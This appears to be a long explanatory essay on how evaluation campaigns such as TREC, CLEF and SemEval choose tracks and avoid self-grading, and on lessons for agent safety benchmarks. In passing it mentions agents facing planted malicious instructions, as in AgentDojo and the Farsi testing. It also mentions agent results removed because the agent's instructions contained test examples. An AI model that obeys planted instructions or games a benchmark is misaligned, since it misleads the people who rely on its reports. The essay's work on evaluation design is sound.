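# How evaluation campaigns choose tracks, label data and stop submitters grading themselves, with lessons for agent safety benchmarks

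## What an evaluation campaign is and who does what

An evaluation campaign is a recurring event in which organisers set common tasks, many research groups submit results, and the organisers score all the results in the same way. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has done this for search systems since 1992. Structural biologists have a campaign for predicting the shapes of proteins, and computational linguists have several, for translation and other language tasks. Groups enter because scores are hard to compare when each laboratory tests on its own data. Many rounds also produce a labelled test set that people outside the campaign can keep using.

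Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code interpreter, have a similar need. A buyer or a regulator may want to know whether one agent behaves more safely than another, and the developer's own claim is weak evidence. Campaign organisers have spent more than thirty years on the practical questions of who picks the tests, who labels the answers and how to stop entrants from marking their own work.

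### Eight campaigns

Each campaign consists of tracks. A track is one task or a family of tasks. CLEF calls a track a lab, and SemEval calls it a task.

- TREC tests search and, more recently, systems that write answers from what they find. It began in 1992, according to NIST's *About TREC*, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, runs it.
- CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum, split off from TREC's cross-language track in 2000, as Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum*. It covers access to information in many languages and media, and a different European university usually hosts it each year.
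- NTCIR is the Japanese counterpart. The National Institute of Informatics has run it since 1997 in cycles of about eighteen months, and NTCIR counts 113 teams in its eighteenth round.
- SemEval sets tasks on the meaning of language. It grew out of Senseval, a 1998 exercise on telling apart the senses of a word, took its present name in 2007, and holds its workshop alongside a larger conference.
- WMT tests machine translation. It started as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later; it has no permanent host, and organisers from universities and companies share the work.
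- CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, dates from 1994. Every two years biologists predict the structures of proteins and other large molecules before the measured structures become public, and a centre at the University of California, Davis, hosts the exercise.
- DREAM has run challenges in biology and medicine since 2006, with the non-profit Sage Bionetworks as its main host.
- MLPerf, which began in 2018, measures how fast hardware and software can train or run machine-learning models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, hosts it.

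### One year of TREC

TREC starts choosing tracks for its next round before the current one ends. The program committee decides which tracks a campaign runs. In NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027*, it asked for proposals by 27 September 2026 and promised decisions by 16 October, which left organizers of new tracks time to plan to attend the TREC 2026 conference in November. Proposals can be at most four pages long. The committee's criteria include a willing coordinator and enough interested groups, and existing tracks must be proposed again.

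The round itself starts early in the new year. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 listed seven tracks, three of them new, and NIST accepted applications until late May. The coordinators were still settling the exact tasks when the call went out, and groups that applied early could join the discussion, which gave them some say over the tasks they would be tested on.

Coordinators release the data in two steps, as NIST's *TREC Lingo* explains for newcomers. In spring, groups get the documents to search, some practice queries and the instructions, which they use to build their systems. The test queries typically arrive only two or three weeks before the deadline. In 2026 most deadlines fell between June and August. Each group puts the test queries through its own system and submits the output, which TREC calls a run. A run might list the top 1,000 documents for each topic, which is a written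 statement of what a user wants to know.

NIST then has people, called assessors, label the results. Nobody could read the whole collection, so NIST merges the top results from many runs and the assessors judge that merged set, a method TREC calls pooling. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes most of NIST's assessors as retired intelligence analysts, whom NIST staff train for each track. By NIST's account, labelling a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

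NIST computes scores from the labels. Two basic scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a topic has twenty relevant documents and a system's first ten results include eight of them, precision at that depth is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. NIST's scoring program calculates about 85 scores for each run.

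Groups were due to get their scores around the end of September 2026. In October they write a "notebook paper" on what they built, which at first only other participants can read, and in November they meet, normally at NIST in Maryland. Revised papers come out in the proceedings the following February, without peer review. The delay is deliberate, to give participants time to write up their work for other conferences before the public sees their methods.

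Campaigns don't always go to plan. In TREC 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks. The most popular track was on retrieval-augmented generation (a system searches for documents and then writes an answer that cites them), and 23 groups submitted 122 runs to it. But the meeting took place online in December, one planned track slipped to 2026, and Soboroff and Awad write of "an uncertain and challenging calendar".

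### Who does what, and who does two things at once

An evaluation campaign needs a sponsor to fund it, a program committee to choose tracks, a coordinator to design and run each track, assessors to label outputs, and submitters, the groups or companies whose systems are evaluated. NIST and the US Department of Defense co-sponsor TREC. Its program committee has members from government, industry and academia, and its coordinators are volunteers.

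One organization or person can hold several of these roles. NIST pays for TREC, employs the committee's chair, Ian Soboroff, hires the assessors, and supplies a coordinator for the track on answering questions about videos. Ellen Voorhees's slides, *Overview of TREC 2014*, list fourteen committee members, and two of them, Voorhees and Ben Carterette, also coordinated tracks that year. The slides don't show whether they stepped aside when the committee discussed those tracks.

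Coordinators sometimes submit runs as well. In a 2024 track on searching news across languages, three teams entered the cross-language tasks and the coordinators added their own baseline runs, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025). Baselines are meant to give other groups a point of comparison, not to win, but they still put the coordinators' own system in the table of results. The TREC 2025 list of participating organisations also includes a team registered as the organisers of the product search track.

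WMT mixes the roles more freely. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from Google, Microsoft and the AI company Cohere, among others. The systems tested included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cohere's Command A. Command A was also one of two large language models used as judges, in place of people, in the automatic ranking that helped decide which systems went on to human evaluation. Professional annotators produced the scores behind the final ranking, which limits the effect of a biased judge, but a system dropped by the automatic ranking never reaches them. For the next round, WMT (2026) announced that people would score every main entry except obviously broken ones. The same announcement lists Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Chinese company Tencent, among others, as sponsors of test translations and human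 evaluation.

CASP separates assessors from submitters more strictly. More than 100 research centres submitted predictions for the 2026 round, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), and independent assessors compare such predictions with laboratory measurements. The assessors and organisers also reserve the right to disqualify extra groups if a laboratory registers several with no valid difference between them.

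Whoever proposes a SemEval task does most of the work. According to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*, task organisers release the data and oversee both the competition and the review of entrants' papers.

| Campaign | Roles that one body combines | Role that other people hold |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | NIST is sponsor, committee chair, employer of assessors and coordinator of some tracks; coordinators can also submit runs | Contract assessors label the outputs in many tracks |
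| WMT | Companies sponsor the test, supply organisers and have their own models in it | Professional annotators score the translations |
| SemEval | Task organisers release data, run the competition and oversee paper review | Submitters build and run the systems |
| CASP | Organisers and assessors jointly police duplicate entries | Independent assessors judge the predictions |

These overlaps matter because each could allow self-evaluation, meaning any arrangement in which a submitter chooses, runs, labels or reports the test of its own system without an outside check. None of the overlaps proves that anyone distorted a result.

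### Agent safety benchmarks

An agent safety benchmark is a repeatable test of whether an agent avoids harmful, unauthorised or careless actions. Suppose a tester gives an office agent a simulated mailbox and a folder of invented files, and tells it to email the supplier spreadsheet to an outside accountant. One sheet of the spreadsheet lists employees' home addresses and bank details, which the accountant does not need. The agent might send the whole file, send a copy without that sheet, ask the user what to do, or refuse.

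A short script can check whether private data leaked by searching the simulated outbox for the bank details. To judge whether the agent noticed the problem or was merely lucky (it may have attached the wrong file), somebody has to read the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Graders also need a rule for scoring the refusal, which protects the employees but leaves the job undone. CASP's assessors can compare a prediction with a measured structure. Here the right answer is partly decided by whoever wrote the test, so who writes it matters more than it does in CASP.

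Most such benchmarks come from a single paper, a company or a government institute. AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text in the data an agent receives can take control of the agent, was introduced in a 2024 paper by researchers at ETH Zurich and a start-up. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, came the same year from a group that included the company Gray Swan AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Often no standing committee oversees the test, no yearly call invites outsiders to propose scenarios, and nobody is responsible for retiring the benchmark when it stops being useful. Once the test is public, an agent's developer can run it in-house and report the score, and readers have to trust that the developer set it up properly.

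### What the public record can prove

Campaigns publish many documents about how they run, including calls for proposals and participation, track rules, overview papers with counts of groups and runs, and agreements that entrants sign. NIST's online archive of TREC 2025 lists the coordinators, runs and participants of individual tracks. CLEF names its steering committee and posts the statute of the association behind it.

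No minutes from TREC's program committee appear to be public, so outsiders can see which tracks it chose but not why. By contrast, SIGIR, the main scholarly society for search research, has public notes of its 2025 business meeting. CLEF's 2025 report gives the number of lab proposals (20), the number accepted (14) and the general criteria, but not why the other six were rejected.

These documents are good evidence of what organisers required and when, and of who held which post, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone complied. NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which bars advertising among other things, says that an organisation in breach may lose its place in future rounds, but it doesn't show whether NIST has ever excluded anyone. Similarly, lists of participating organisations don't show whether the people who ran a track contributed to their university's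 entries. The University of Waterloo, for example, is listed as a 2025 participant, and its researchers coordinate the 2026 track on retrieval-augmented generation.

NIST reports that the effectiveness of retrieval systems roughly doubled in TREC's first six years. This is the organiser's account of its own success, and nobody knows how much search would have improved without TREC. The scores also measure the system a group chose to enter, which may not be the one it sells. Companies can submit a research prototype, and NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* allows for entrants who deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. This is harmless in search research, but a buyer would learn little about the agent on the market from a prototype's safety score.

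The records also contain plain mistakes. NIST's pages give both 1991 and 1992 as the year TREC started. One page of the Protein Structure Prediction Center calls the 2024 round CASP17, though CASP17 took place in 2026. NIST's *TRECVID Task Proposal Process*, for TREC's former sister campaign on video, invites proposals for 2026 with a deadline of 1 November 2023. The same page records that organisers used to choose video tasks informally, and introduced written proposals when requests outgrew the seven available places.

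## Choosing, renewing and ending tracks

A campaign can run only a few tracks at once because each one needs data, assessors and a coordinator's time. TRECVID, the video campaign, therefore stopped choosing tasks informally once requests exceeded its limit of seven, and began asking for written proposals of up to three pages. NIST requires eight items in each proposal, and four of them concern labelling: what people must label, where they will do it and with what existing funding, what expertise they need, and how long it will take. TRECVID selects proposals using the same four criteria as TREC.

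### What a TREC proposal has to contain

Proposers for TREC 2027 have four pages in which to give NIST eight things:

1. A description of the retrieval task.
2. The documents that systems will search, and whether the proposers already have them. If not, will they have them by January 2027, when the round begins?
3. How people will judge the results, what special qualifications those people need, and any unusual procedure for judging.
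4. Any automatic scoring, and how the proposers will verify that it is correct.
5. What they expect to learn.
6. Who will take part.
7. Whether other researchers will be able to reuse the test collection.
8. The coordinators' names and what each of them will do. The committee doesn't need biographies, but it wants every coordinator to have "a clear role to play".

The program committee judges the answers on four criteria: a strong advocate to coordinate the track as a volunteer, enough interested researchers to make the track viable, sufficient resources (suitable documents, and assessors who know the subject), and a fit with the other tracks. NIST publishes no weights for these. The importance of the problem is not a criterion, although proposers must state their goals. A committee member would struggle to defend a yes vote on these criteria alone for a topic they think is very important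 if they know of only three groups working on it.

The labelling plan is probably the hardest part to write. NIST tries to provide human assessors for as many tracks as possible, but it can't predict its resources a year ahead, so every proposal must contain a concrete plan for writing the topics and judging the results without NIST's help. Proposers also have to estimate how long the judging will take. A laboratory with its own budget for assessors can commit to such a plan more easily than a small group without one.

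The committee considers proposals to continue current tracks alongside proposals for new ones. Coordinators who reapply must explain how the next round fits into a longer plan for their track. NIST warns that the committee will generally have to end an existing track to make room for a new one, and that it may choose no new tracks at all. So a new proposal has to be better than a track that already has documents, guidelines and participants.

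The calendar makes renewal harder to judge. Proposals for 2027 were due about three days before NIST expected to return the scores for the 2026 round, so coordinators of a first-year track had to argue for a second year before seeing the first year's official results. The committee's decisions were due a month before participants met to discuss what had gone right and wrong. The committee can look at how many groups submitted runs, but it has had little time to find out whether the test separated good systems from bad ones.

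### What changed between 1999 and 2027

NIST's *TREC Tracks*, a slide from TREC-8 in 1999, listed four influences on which tracks were chosen: participants' interests, whether the task suited TREC, sponsors' needs, and limited resources. Anyone with a new idea generally needed a concrete plan by the end of the preceding conference. By December 2002 the program committee had set up a procedure for proposing tracks, according to a NIST web page also titled *TREC Tracks* (2002). Proposals are now due about seven weeks before the conference, so people can no longer meet there in November, sketch a track together and run it the following year.

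NIST's *Call for Proposals for TREC 2023* is close enough to the 2027 version for a line-by-line comparison. (It has a deadline of September 2023 for a round that began in January 2023, presumably a misprint for 2022.) The four criteria are identical, and so is the rule that current tracks must reapply. The required answers are different:

| Subject | TREC 2023 | TREC 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of required answers | Seven | Eight |
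| Human labelling | Proposers say whether NIST or somebody else will do it | Proposers need a plan that doesn't rely on NIST |
| Automatic scoring | No question about it | Proposers must explain how they will validate it |
| Documents | In hand? | In hand, or available by January? |
| Coordinators | Names | Names and a role for each |

Most of these changes move work and risk from NIST to the volunteers. NIST justifies the labelling rule by saying that it can't forecast its resources. The tasks also take more work to judge than they used to. Soboroff and Awad describe the current methods for evaluating written answers as labour-intensive, since an assessor has to compare each generated sentence with a list of facts or questions that a good answer should cover. NIST doesn't say why each coordinator must have a role, but the requirement would discourage proposers from adding well-known people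 who do no work.

### The 2026 selection and the tracks that ended

Four of the seven tracks for 2026 continued from 2025. They cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), reports written from news in several languages (RAGTIME), questions about videos, and choosing which language model to send a question to (Million LLM). The new tracks are Change Detection, User Simulation and AutoJudge. In Change Detection, a system follows a subject for an expert reader and ranks each day's documents by importance and novelty. User Simulation covers programs that stand in for human searchers and how to tell whether one is good enough. AutoJudge tests language models as graders.

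Change Detection is not entirely new, since organisers had planned it for 2025 and postponed it by a year. AutoJudge takes unusually little extra work to add, because its coordinators collect outputs that groups have already submitted to other tracks and compare the automatic grades with labels that assessors were already going to produce. Reusing other tracks' data in this way may help a new track join a campaign that is already full, since it needs less of the campaign's scarce resources.

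TREC ran ten tracks in 2025, and six did not return in 2026. Soboroff and Awad announce the end of only one, a conversational search track called IKAT. The other five are missing from the 2026 list without explanation: video search, biomedical answers, judging the trustworthiness of news, product search, and "tip-of-the-tongue" search, for people who half remember a film or a book. Low participation can't fully explain their absence. Million LLM came back after attracting six groups and video question answering after seven, while the dropped biomedical and news tracks had ten each and tip-of-the-tongue search had nine. The coordinators of the missing tracks may have been tired and not applied, or the committee may have turned them down, but outsiders can't tell which.

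Most TREC tracks don't last long. Soboroff and Awad list the number of groups in every track since 1992. Of the roughly sixty tracks that ended before 2025, nearly two thirds ran for three rounds or fewer. Question answering and web search lasted longest, with twelve rounds each. Some tracks ended while they were still popular. The original "ad hoc" search task ended after 1999, although 41 of that year's 66 groups took part in it.

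A subject can continue after its track ends, however. IKAT succeeded an earlier conversational track that ran from 2019 to 2022, and RAGTIME succeeded NeuCLIR, the track on searching news across languages. Each change gave the coordinators a chance to redesign the task, but it also broke the series of results. That would be a problem in a safety campaign, where a regulator may want to know whether this year's agents leak less private data than last year's. Such a campaign could still rotate most of its tracks, but it would need to keep some part of the test stable.

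### CLEF's peer review and its regulars

A Lab Organising Committee peer-reviews CLEF's labs, and had about three weeks to decide on the proposals for 2026. In its template for institutions that want to host the conference, CLEF lets the host suggest candidates to chair this committee but makes the Steering Committee responsible for the selection, because the choice of lab chairs shapes CLEF's identity and direction.

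CLEF's 2026 *Call for Lab Proposals* asks more of a continuing lab than TREC does. Its organisers must report how many participants and runs each task had in previous years, explain clearly why another edition is needed, list the changes, and discuss what they have learned or hope to learn. Organisers of a new lab must explain why the community needs it. All organisers must show that each task can attract enough participants, and a lab with more than three tasks needs a strong justification, to avoid what CLEF calls "useless fragmentation".

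CLEF's published criteria for choosing labs have changed over the years. *CLEF 2010 Call for Lab Proposals* (Meij, 2009) said that reviewers would consider the soundness of the method, the feasibility of the task, the use case and its potential market, the number of likely participants, and whether the lab was on a path to growth. Reviewers would also try to limit overlap with other campaigns and "inflation" in the number of labs. *Report on CLEF 2019* (Braschler, Cappellato and colleagues, 2019) omits the market and lists topical relevance, novelty, the likely number of participants, the quality of the organising team and "potential impact on future world affairs". CLEF can't have applied that last criterion very literally, since it later accepted a lab on translating puns. *Report on the 13th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* (Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2022)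 and *Report on the 14th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* (Aliannejadi, Arampatzis and colleagues, 2023) repeat the 2019 list word for word.

The *Preface* to CLEF's 2024 proceedings mentions only innovation and the quality of the data a lab would create. The 2026 call requires enough information to judge relevance, timeliness, scientific quality, benefit to the research community and the proposers' competence. The most persistent requirement is the expected number of participants, which proposers had to address in both 2010 and 2026.

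Unlike TREC, CLEF publishes the number of proposals it receives. The figures below include an early round that Ferro, of the University of Padua, described in the magazine ERCIM News. The 2012 figures count workshops, and the split for 2025 comes from comparing that year's labs with those of 2024.

| Round | Proposals | Accepted | Continuing | New or returning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
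| 2012 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Ferro |
| 2020 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Braschler and colleagues |
| 2022 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 4 | Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues |
| 2023 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 3 | Aliannejadi and colleagues |
| 2024 | 23 | 14 | 12 | 2 | CLEF |
| 2025 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues |
| 2026 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 2 | Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues |

CLEF accepted between 61% and 93% of proposals in these rounds, but getting in is much easier for existing labs than for new ones. Twelve of the 13 labs from 2023 continued in 2024, 13 of the 14 from 2024 continued in 2025, and all 14 from 2025 continued in 2026. If each existing lab submitted one proposal a year, then new labs submitted between 16 and 18 proposals for 2024 and 2025 combined, and CLEF accepted three of them.

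Existing labs may write better proposals. They have data, participants and proof that they can finish on time, all of which reviewers look for. Reviewers may also favour people they know. The published numbers fit both explanations, and they suggest that asking every lab to justify itself each year produces little turnover unless the campaign also fixes the number of places, as TREC does. CLEF made room for its two additions in 2026 by growing from fourteen labs to sixteen.

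In these figures too, some of the labs counted as new had run before. The 2012 count includes INEX, an established campaign on searching structured documents that had decided to join CLEF. One of the two labs added in 2026, on people and places in historical texts, had already run in 2020 and 2022. The only wholly new lab that year was FinMMEval, which tests AI systems on financial tasks.

CLEF started a mentoring programme in 2019 for people who had never organised a lab. A mentor comments on their draft proposal and, if the idea fits within the scope of an existing lab, introduces them to its organisers so that they can work together. Some topics may therefore enter CLEF as tasks within existing labs and not be counted as new labs. BioASQ, a lab on biomedical questions, grew from three tasks in 2023 to six in 2025, although it isn't clear whether mentoring contributed.

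The reports don't give a success rate for mentored proposals. Newcomers who wanted mentoring for 2026 had to write to the two lab chairs, who also lead the committee that reviews the proposals. The call has no rule on whether mentors step aside when the committee discusses a proposal they helped to write. Organisers who copy the programme could avoid this overlap by recruiting mentors from outside the committee.

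### SemEval's preference for new tasks

SemEval, by contrast, says in the second call for its 2027 round that it will prefer innovative new tasks to repeats of old ones, all else being equal. Organisers who rerun a task have to cover substantially new ground, and a single addition, such as one more language, is not enough. SemEval also discourages keeping an old task and attaching new subtasks to it.

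Area experts review the proposals. SemEval warns that these reviewers may not know its recent tasks, so each three-page proposal has to make sense to an outsider. This should give existing organisers less of an advantage than they would have if SemEval regulars reviewed the proposals. The reviewers consider novelty, likely participation, the quality and legal status of the data, the evaluation method, the expected effect on later research, and ethics. They ask whether annotators will agree to a meaningful degree and whether the task leaves systems room to improve on a simple baseline.

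A safety campaign would need to think before copying that last test. If most agents already refuse to email bank details to a stranger, a researcher learns little from checking this again, but a buyer still wants to know which agents don't.

SemEval rejects without review any proposal that has only one organiser, because running a task takes a lot of time. It recommends at least three or four. The second organiser must be properly committed, and nobody may lead more than one task. SemEval is also unlikely to accept several tasks that share organisers, since one overworked person could delay them all. TREC is more relaxed about people organising several tracks. Eugene Yang of Johns Hopkins University, for example, coordinates both AutoJudge and RAGTIME in 2026.

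SemEval may cancel an accepted task that misses important deadlines, because participants need enough time to build good systems. For the 2027 round, organisers had to have sample data ready by 15 July 2026, training data by 1 September and test data by 1 December, almost six weeks before the evaluation starts. SemEval will consider extenuating circumstances, and it encourages the organisers of a cancelled task to apply again the following year. The call doesn't say how often SemEval has cancelled a task, and the threat alone may be enough to keep most organisers on schedule.

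Ethics rules can exclude a whole subject. SemEval won't accept tasks aimed at identifying specific people, and it tells proposers to avoid medical decision-making, especially on mental health. But CLEF has for years run eRisk, a lab in which systems look for signs of depression or eating disorders in what people write online. Both positions are defensible, and a proposer turned away by one campaign could reasonably try the other. Organisers of an agent safety campaign would have to decide whether to accept scenarios that involve self-harm or weapons, and would do better to decide in the call for proposals, before anyone spends months writing a test.

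### Trial runs

Several campaigns have ways to try out a task before fully adopting it. SemEval strongly encourages proposers to run a pilot first, with some initial data and baselines, so that they can find problems before those problems delay the task. CLEF advises people new to its format to start with a workshop where they can discuss the design. Ferro gives the example of CHiC, on searching museum and library collections, which was a workshop in 2011 and became a full lab in 2012. NTCIR divides its tasks into core and pilot tasks.

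UniAgent, which tests AI agents on university administration, recently entered CLEF by this route. It first ran in 2026 as part of the AnalytiCup, a competition at the CIKM conference, and CLEF then accepted it as a lab for 2027. Its organisers chose university administration because the procedures are standardised and well documented, so they can specify what a correct result looks like. They had not yet published the tasks when they announced the acceptance, and the description does not suggest that safety is the main subject. Still, someone proposing an agent safety track could also run it elsewhere first, so that they have a working test environment when they apply to CLEF.

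### What the criteria leave out

Whether a track exists depends mostly on whether it has an interested sponsor, a volunteer and many participants. Each requirement has a practical justification but leaves something out.

Sponsors' influence is the hardest to assess. NIST listed sponsors' needs as an influence in 1999, and the 2027 call still says that the set of tracks depends on the interests of participants and sponsors. But the four criteria don't mention sponsors, so proposers can't tell how much a sponsor's wishes count or whether a sponsor can block a track. The US Department of Defense co-sponsors TREC, but the committee has also run tracks outside defence, on podcasts and online shopping. Campaigns have reason to listen to sponsors, who pay for much of the work and may use the results of tests they request. This argument would be easier to accept if campaigns published which tracks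 sponsors had requested. For 2026, NIST lists an affiliation for every coordinator except the five who run Change Detection, so readers can't see which institutions are behind that track.

Volunteers coordinate the tracks, which favours people whose employers let them spend a year on the work. NIST names 39 coordinators for the seven tracks of 2026. Of the 34 with a listed affiliation, 29 work at universities, three at Microsoft or the data company Snowflake, one at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and one at NIST. None of them works at a hospital, a court or a consumer group, though people there also depend on search. This gap would be more serious for agent safety, because the people an agent can harm, such as employees whose bank details it leaks, are often not its users and have no research group to propose a track for them.

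SemEval's organisers defend the requirement by arguing that tasks without enough support run late and let participants down, which seems right. A campaign could keep the rule and still cover more topics by finding coordinators for topics that others have suggested. CLEF's mentoring partly does this, but it only helps people who already want to run a lab.

The demand for participants has the best technical justification. Soboroff and Awad explain that pooling depends on having enough runs, of enough different kinds, to find the vast majority of relevant documents. Any document that no run brings into the pool counts as irrelevant. If three similar systems supply all the results, the assessors never see the relevant documents that those systems miss. A different kind of system, tested later on the same collection, might find those documents and get no credit.

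They also describe how the computer scientist Justin Zobel tested whether pooling works. He scored each run in an early TREC collection twice, once with all the labels and once without the relevant documents that only that run had found. The second score is a rough estimate of how the system would have done if it had been submitted too late to contribute to the pool. For the 1996 ad hoc task, which had 28 groups, the extra documents raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. For the 1994 task, the average was 2.2%. So with a few dozen groups, late systems could be compared fairly. Later collections were less reliable because the number of documents grew much faster than the number assessors could judge.

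This defence is weaker for the tasks that now dominate TREC. When a system writes an answer, the wording is new each time, so assessors can't look it up among the answers they have already judged. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that current methods for such tasks don't produce reusable collections. Extra participants still make the comparison more interesting, but they no longer help complete a set of labels that later researchers can rely on. The same would be true of agents, because their transcripts differ between runs.

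Useful but unglamorous work has trouble attracting participants. CENTRE, a joint effort by TREC, CLEF and NTCIR, asked groups to reproduce the best results of earlier rounds, which is a direct check on a campaign's value. Researchers get more credit for a new method than for repeating someone else's, and only one group took part at TREC, where the track ran once. CLEF ran it as a lab in 2019 but did not continue it in 2020.

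In an agent safety campaign, a participation rule would also give the companies under test some control over the tests. A company whose agent often leaks private data has a good reason to avoid a track on leaks, and if several companies do, the track no longer looks viable. Organisers could count the people who need the result as well as those willing to enter, or judge a track by the data it produces. FIRE (2026), the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, comes close to the second option by telling proposers that creating high-quality evaluation datasets matters more than solving the task.

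## Deciding what an agent safety campaign should test

Whoever writes an agent safety benchmark usually decides what it covers. A research group may pick a subject because it will make a good paper, and a company may pick one because it worries about its own product. MLCommons (the consortium behind MLPerf) and an international network of government AI institutes have tried to choose subjects on behalf of more people. Their published accounts describe members discussing what to test, but don't mention competing written proposals like those TREC requires.

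A track procedure would make people answer practical questions before they build anything. Many published benchmark papers leave such questions open. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers on how fully they described the test, its software, the model settings, the cost and the failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none specified the test environment fully enough for another group to verify that its copy was identical. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so a second reader might change the averages but would be unlikely to disagree about the missing cost figures.

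### The MLCommons ladder

MLCommons started from the needs of people who launch products. It asked its community which evaluations they would want to see before deciding, in 2026, whether to release an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. It then co-hosted a summit on agent reliability with four partners, including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the French national metrology laboratory. Thirty-four organisations attended. Afterwards, MLCommons announced a joint effort to write a standard, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce among the contributors.

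In December 2025 the group published a first version of its plan, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025). It arranges tests of an agent in order, separately for each job the agent might do. Most of the examples concern an airline's booking agent.

| Level | Question | Example of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Do research benchmarks suggest that the agent may be able to do the job? | High scores on a published airline test |
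| R1 Capable | Can it do the job in usual circumstances? | It books London when the user asks for London |
| R2 Bounded | Does it stay within its supported tasks? | It declines to buy concert tickets |
| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential data? | It doesn't reveal which flight the user's ex-girlfriend is on |
| R3b Controlled | Does it involve the user and get consent? | It asks before charging a saved card |
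| R3c Robust | Does it cope with unusual or unclear situations? | It asks whether "Portland" means Maine or Oregon |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack and misuse? | It ignores an order to sell first-class seats for $1 |
| R5 Reliable | Is it predictable, fair and able to explain itself? | It gives the true reason for a high fare |

MLCommons can test an agent at the three R3 levels in parallel, or require it to do well enough at one level before testing it at the next. MLCommons also builds benchmarks in stages. A benchmark good enough to guide a purchase is expensive, so MLCommons will make one for a job only when cheaper research benchmarks suggest that some product is nearly ready. McGregor and colleagues set no numerical threshold for this and describe the decision as qualitative.

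MLCommons illustrates the rule with fictional agents that order stock for a corner shop. One scores 54% at R1 and is therefore "not eligible" for any later level, so nobody checks whether it leaks data. The best agent reaches R3 but scores 23% for robustness, which rules it out of security testing.

The first real results cover four jobs: airline booking, handling retail orders, phone support and running a vending machine. For the first three, McGregor and colleagues looked at how often agents passed the same task four times in a row, and judged that no agent did so often enough to justify an R1 benchmark. For the vending machine, they compared profits with an arbitrary target of $10,000 and concluded that agents might be ready. All four results concern how well agents do the job. MLCommons had not yet used the ladder to test any agent for leaks or resistance to attack.

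The paper has 33 authors. Its four lead authors list affiliations with the non-profit AVERI, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Oxford. None of the six people credited with writing further text lists an affiliation with a large AI company. Employees of Microsoft, ServiceNow and Qualcomm joined the weekly meetings. The last author, Peter Mattson, is a Google engineer who co-chairs the working group and is president of MLCommons, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

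### What the ladder puts off

The ladder does save effort. McGregor and colleagues expect that buyers will eventually need tests for thousands of jobs, and no organisation could build eight levels of tests for each. Testing capability first also helps evaluators avoid mistaking incompetence for caution. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Canada's AI safety institute, which studied agents working in Farsi. Two agents resisted planted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team looked closer and concluded that the agents were worse at using the tools they needed to do the harm in Farsi, not more cautious.

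But research benchmarks are an unreliable basis for deciding when to start, because both high and low scores can mislead. McGregor and colleagues rightly warn that a high score may come from exploiting the test. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) records in *TAU-bench Airline* that it removed a set of airline results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. McGregor and colleagues also argue that a low score safely shows that an agent can't do a job, which is too optimistic. HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the original airline test's 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent can fail such a task by doing the right thing, and MLCommons could then postpone tests of a product that is already good enough to sell.

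Agents can also improve faster than a consortium can build tests. Phone support was not ready for R1 in December 2025. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* now lists a top score of 99.3% on the same benchmark, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That score counts single attempts, but an agent with that average should pass four times in a row on at least 97% of tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has moved the benchmark to the "legacy" part of its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Yet in September 2026 MLCommons still had no separate entry for agent safety in its list of benchmarks. In July it had added a benchmark to MLPerf that measures how efficiently computer systems run agents. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) names AMD, Intel and NVIDIA as partners, and chip makers have an obvious use for efficiency results.

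The ladder's order rests on the claim that people are unlikely to care whether an agent is confidential or secure if it can't do its job. That is true of a careful buyer, but the woman whose flight the airline agent reveals does care, and a company may well deploy an agent that gets only half its bookings right. Making an agent more competent also doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Narayanan (2026) reports that across 15 models, recent gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability, a measure that included safety.

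McGregor and colleagues also plan to test jobs in the order in which products approach the market. An agent that handles addresses for a women's refuge will never have many buyers, so that job would wait a long time, even though a single leak could get somebody killed. Rare failures can also be neglected because finding them takes many runs. If an agent leaks data once in a thousand jobs, testers need about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* notes that even infrequent failures can block deployment if they are severe enough.

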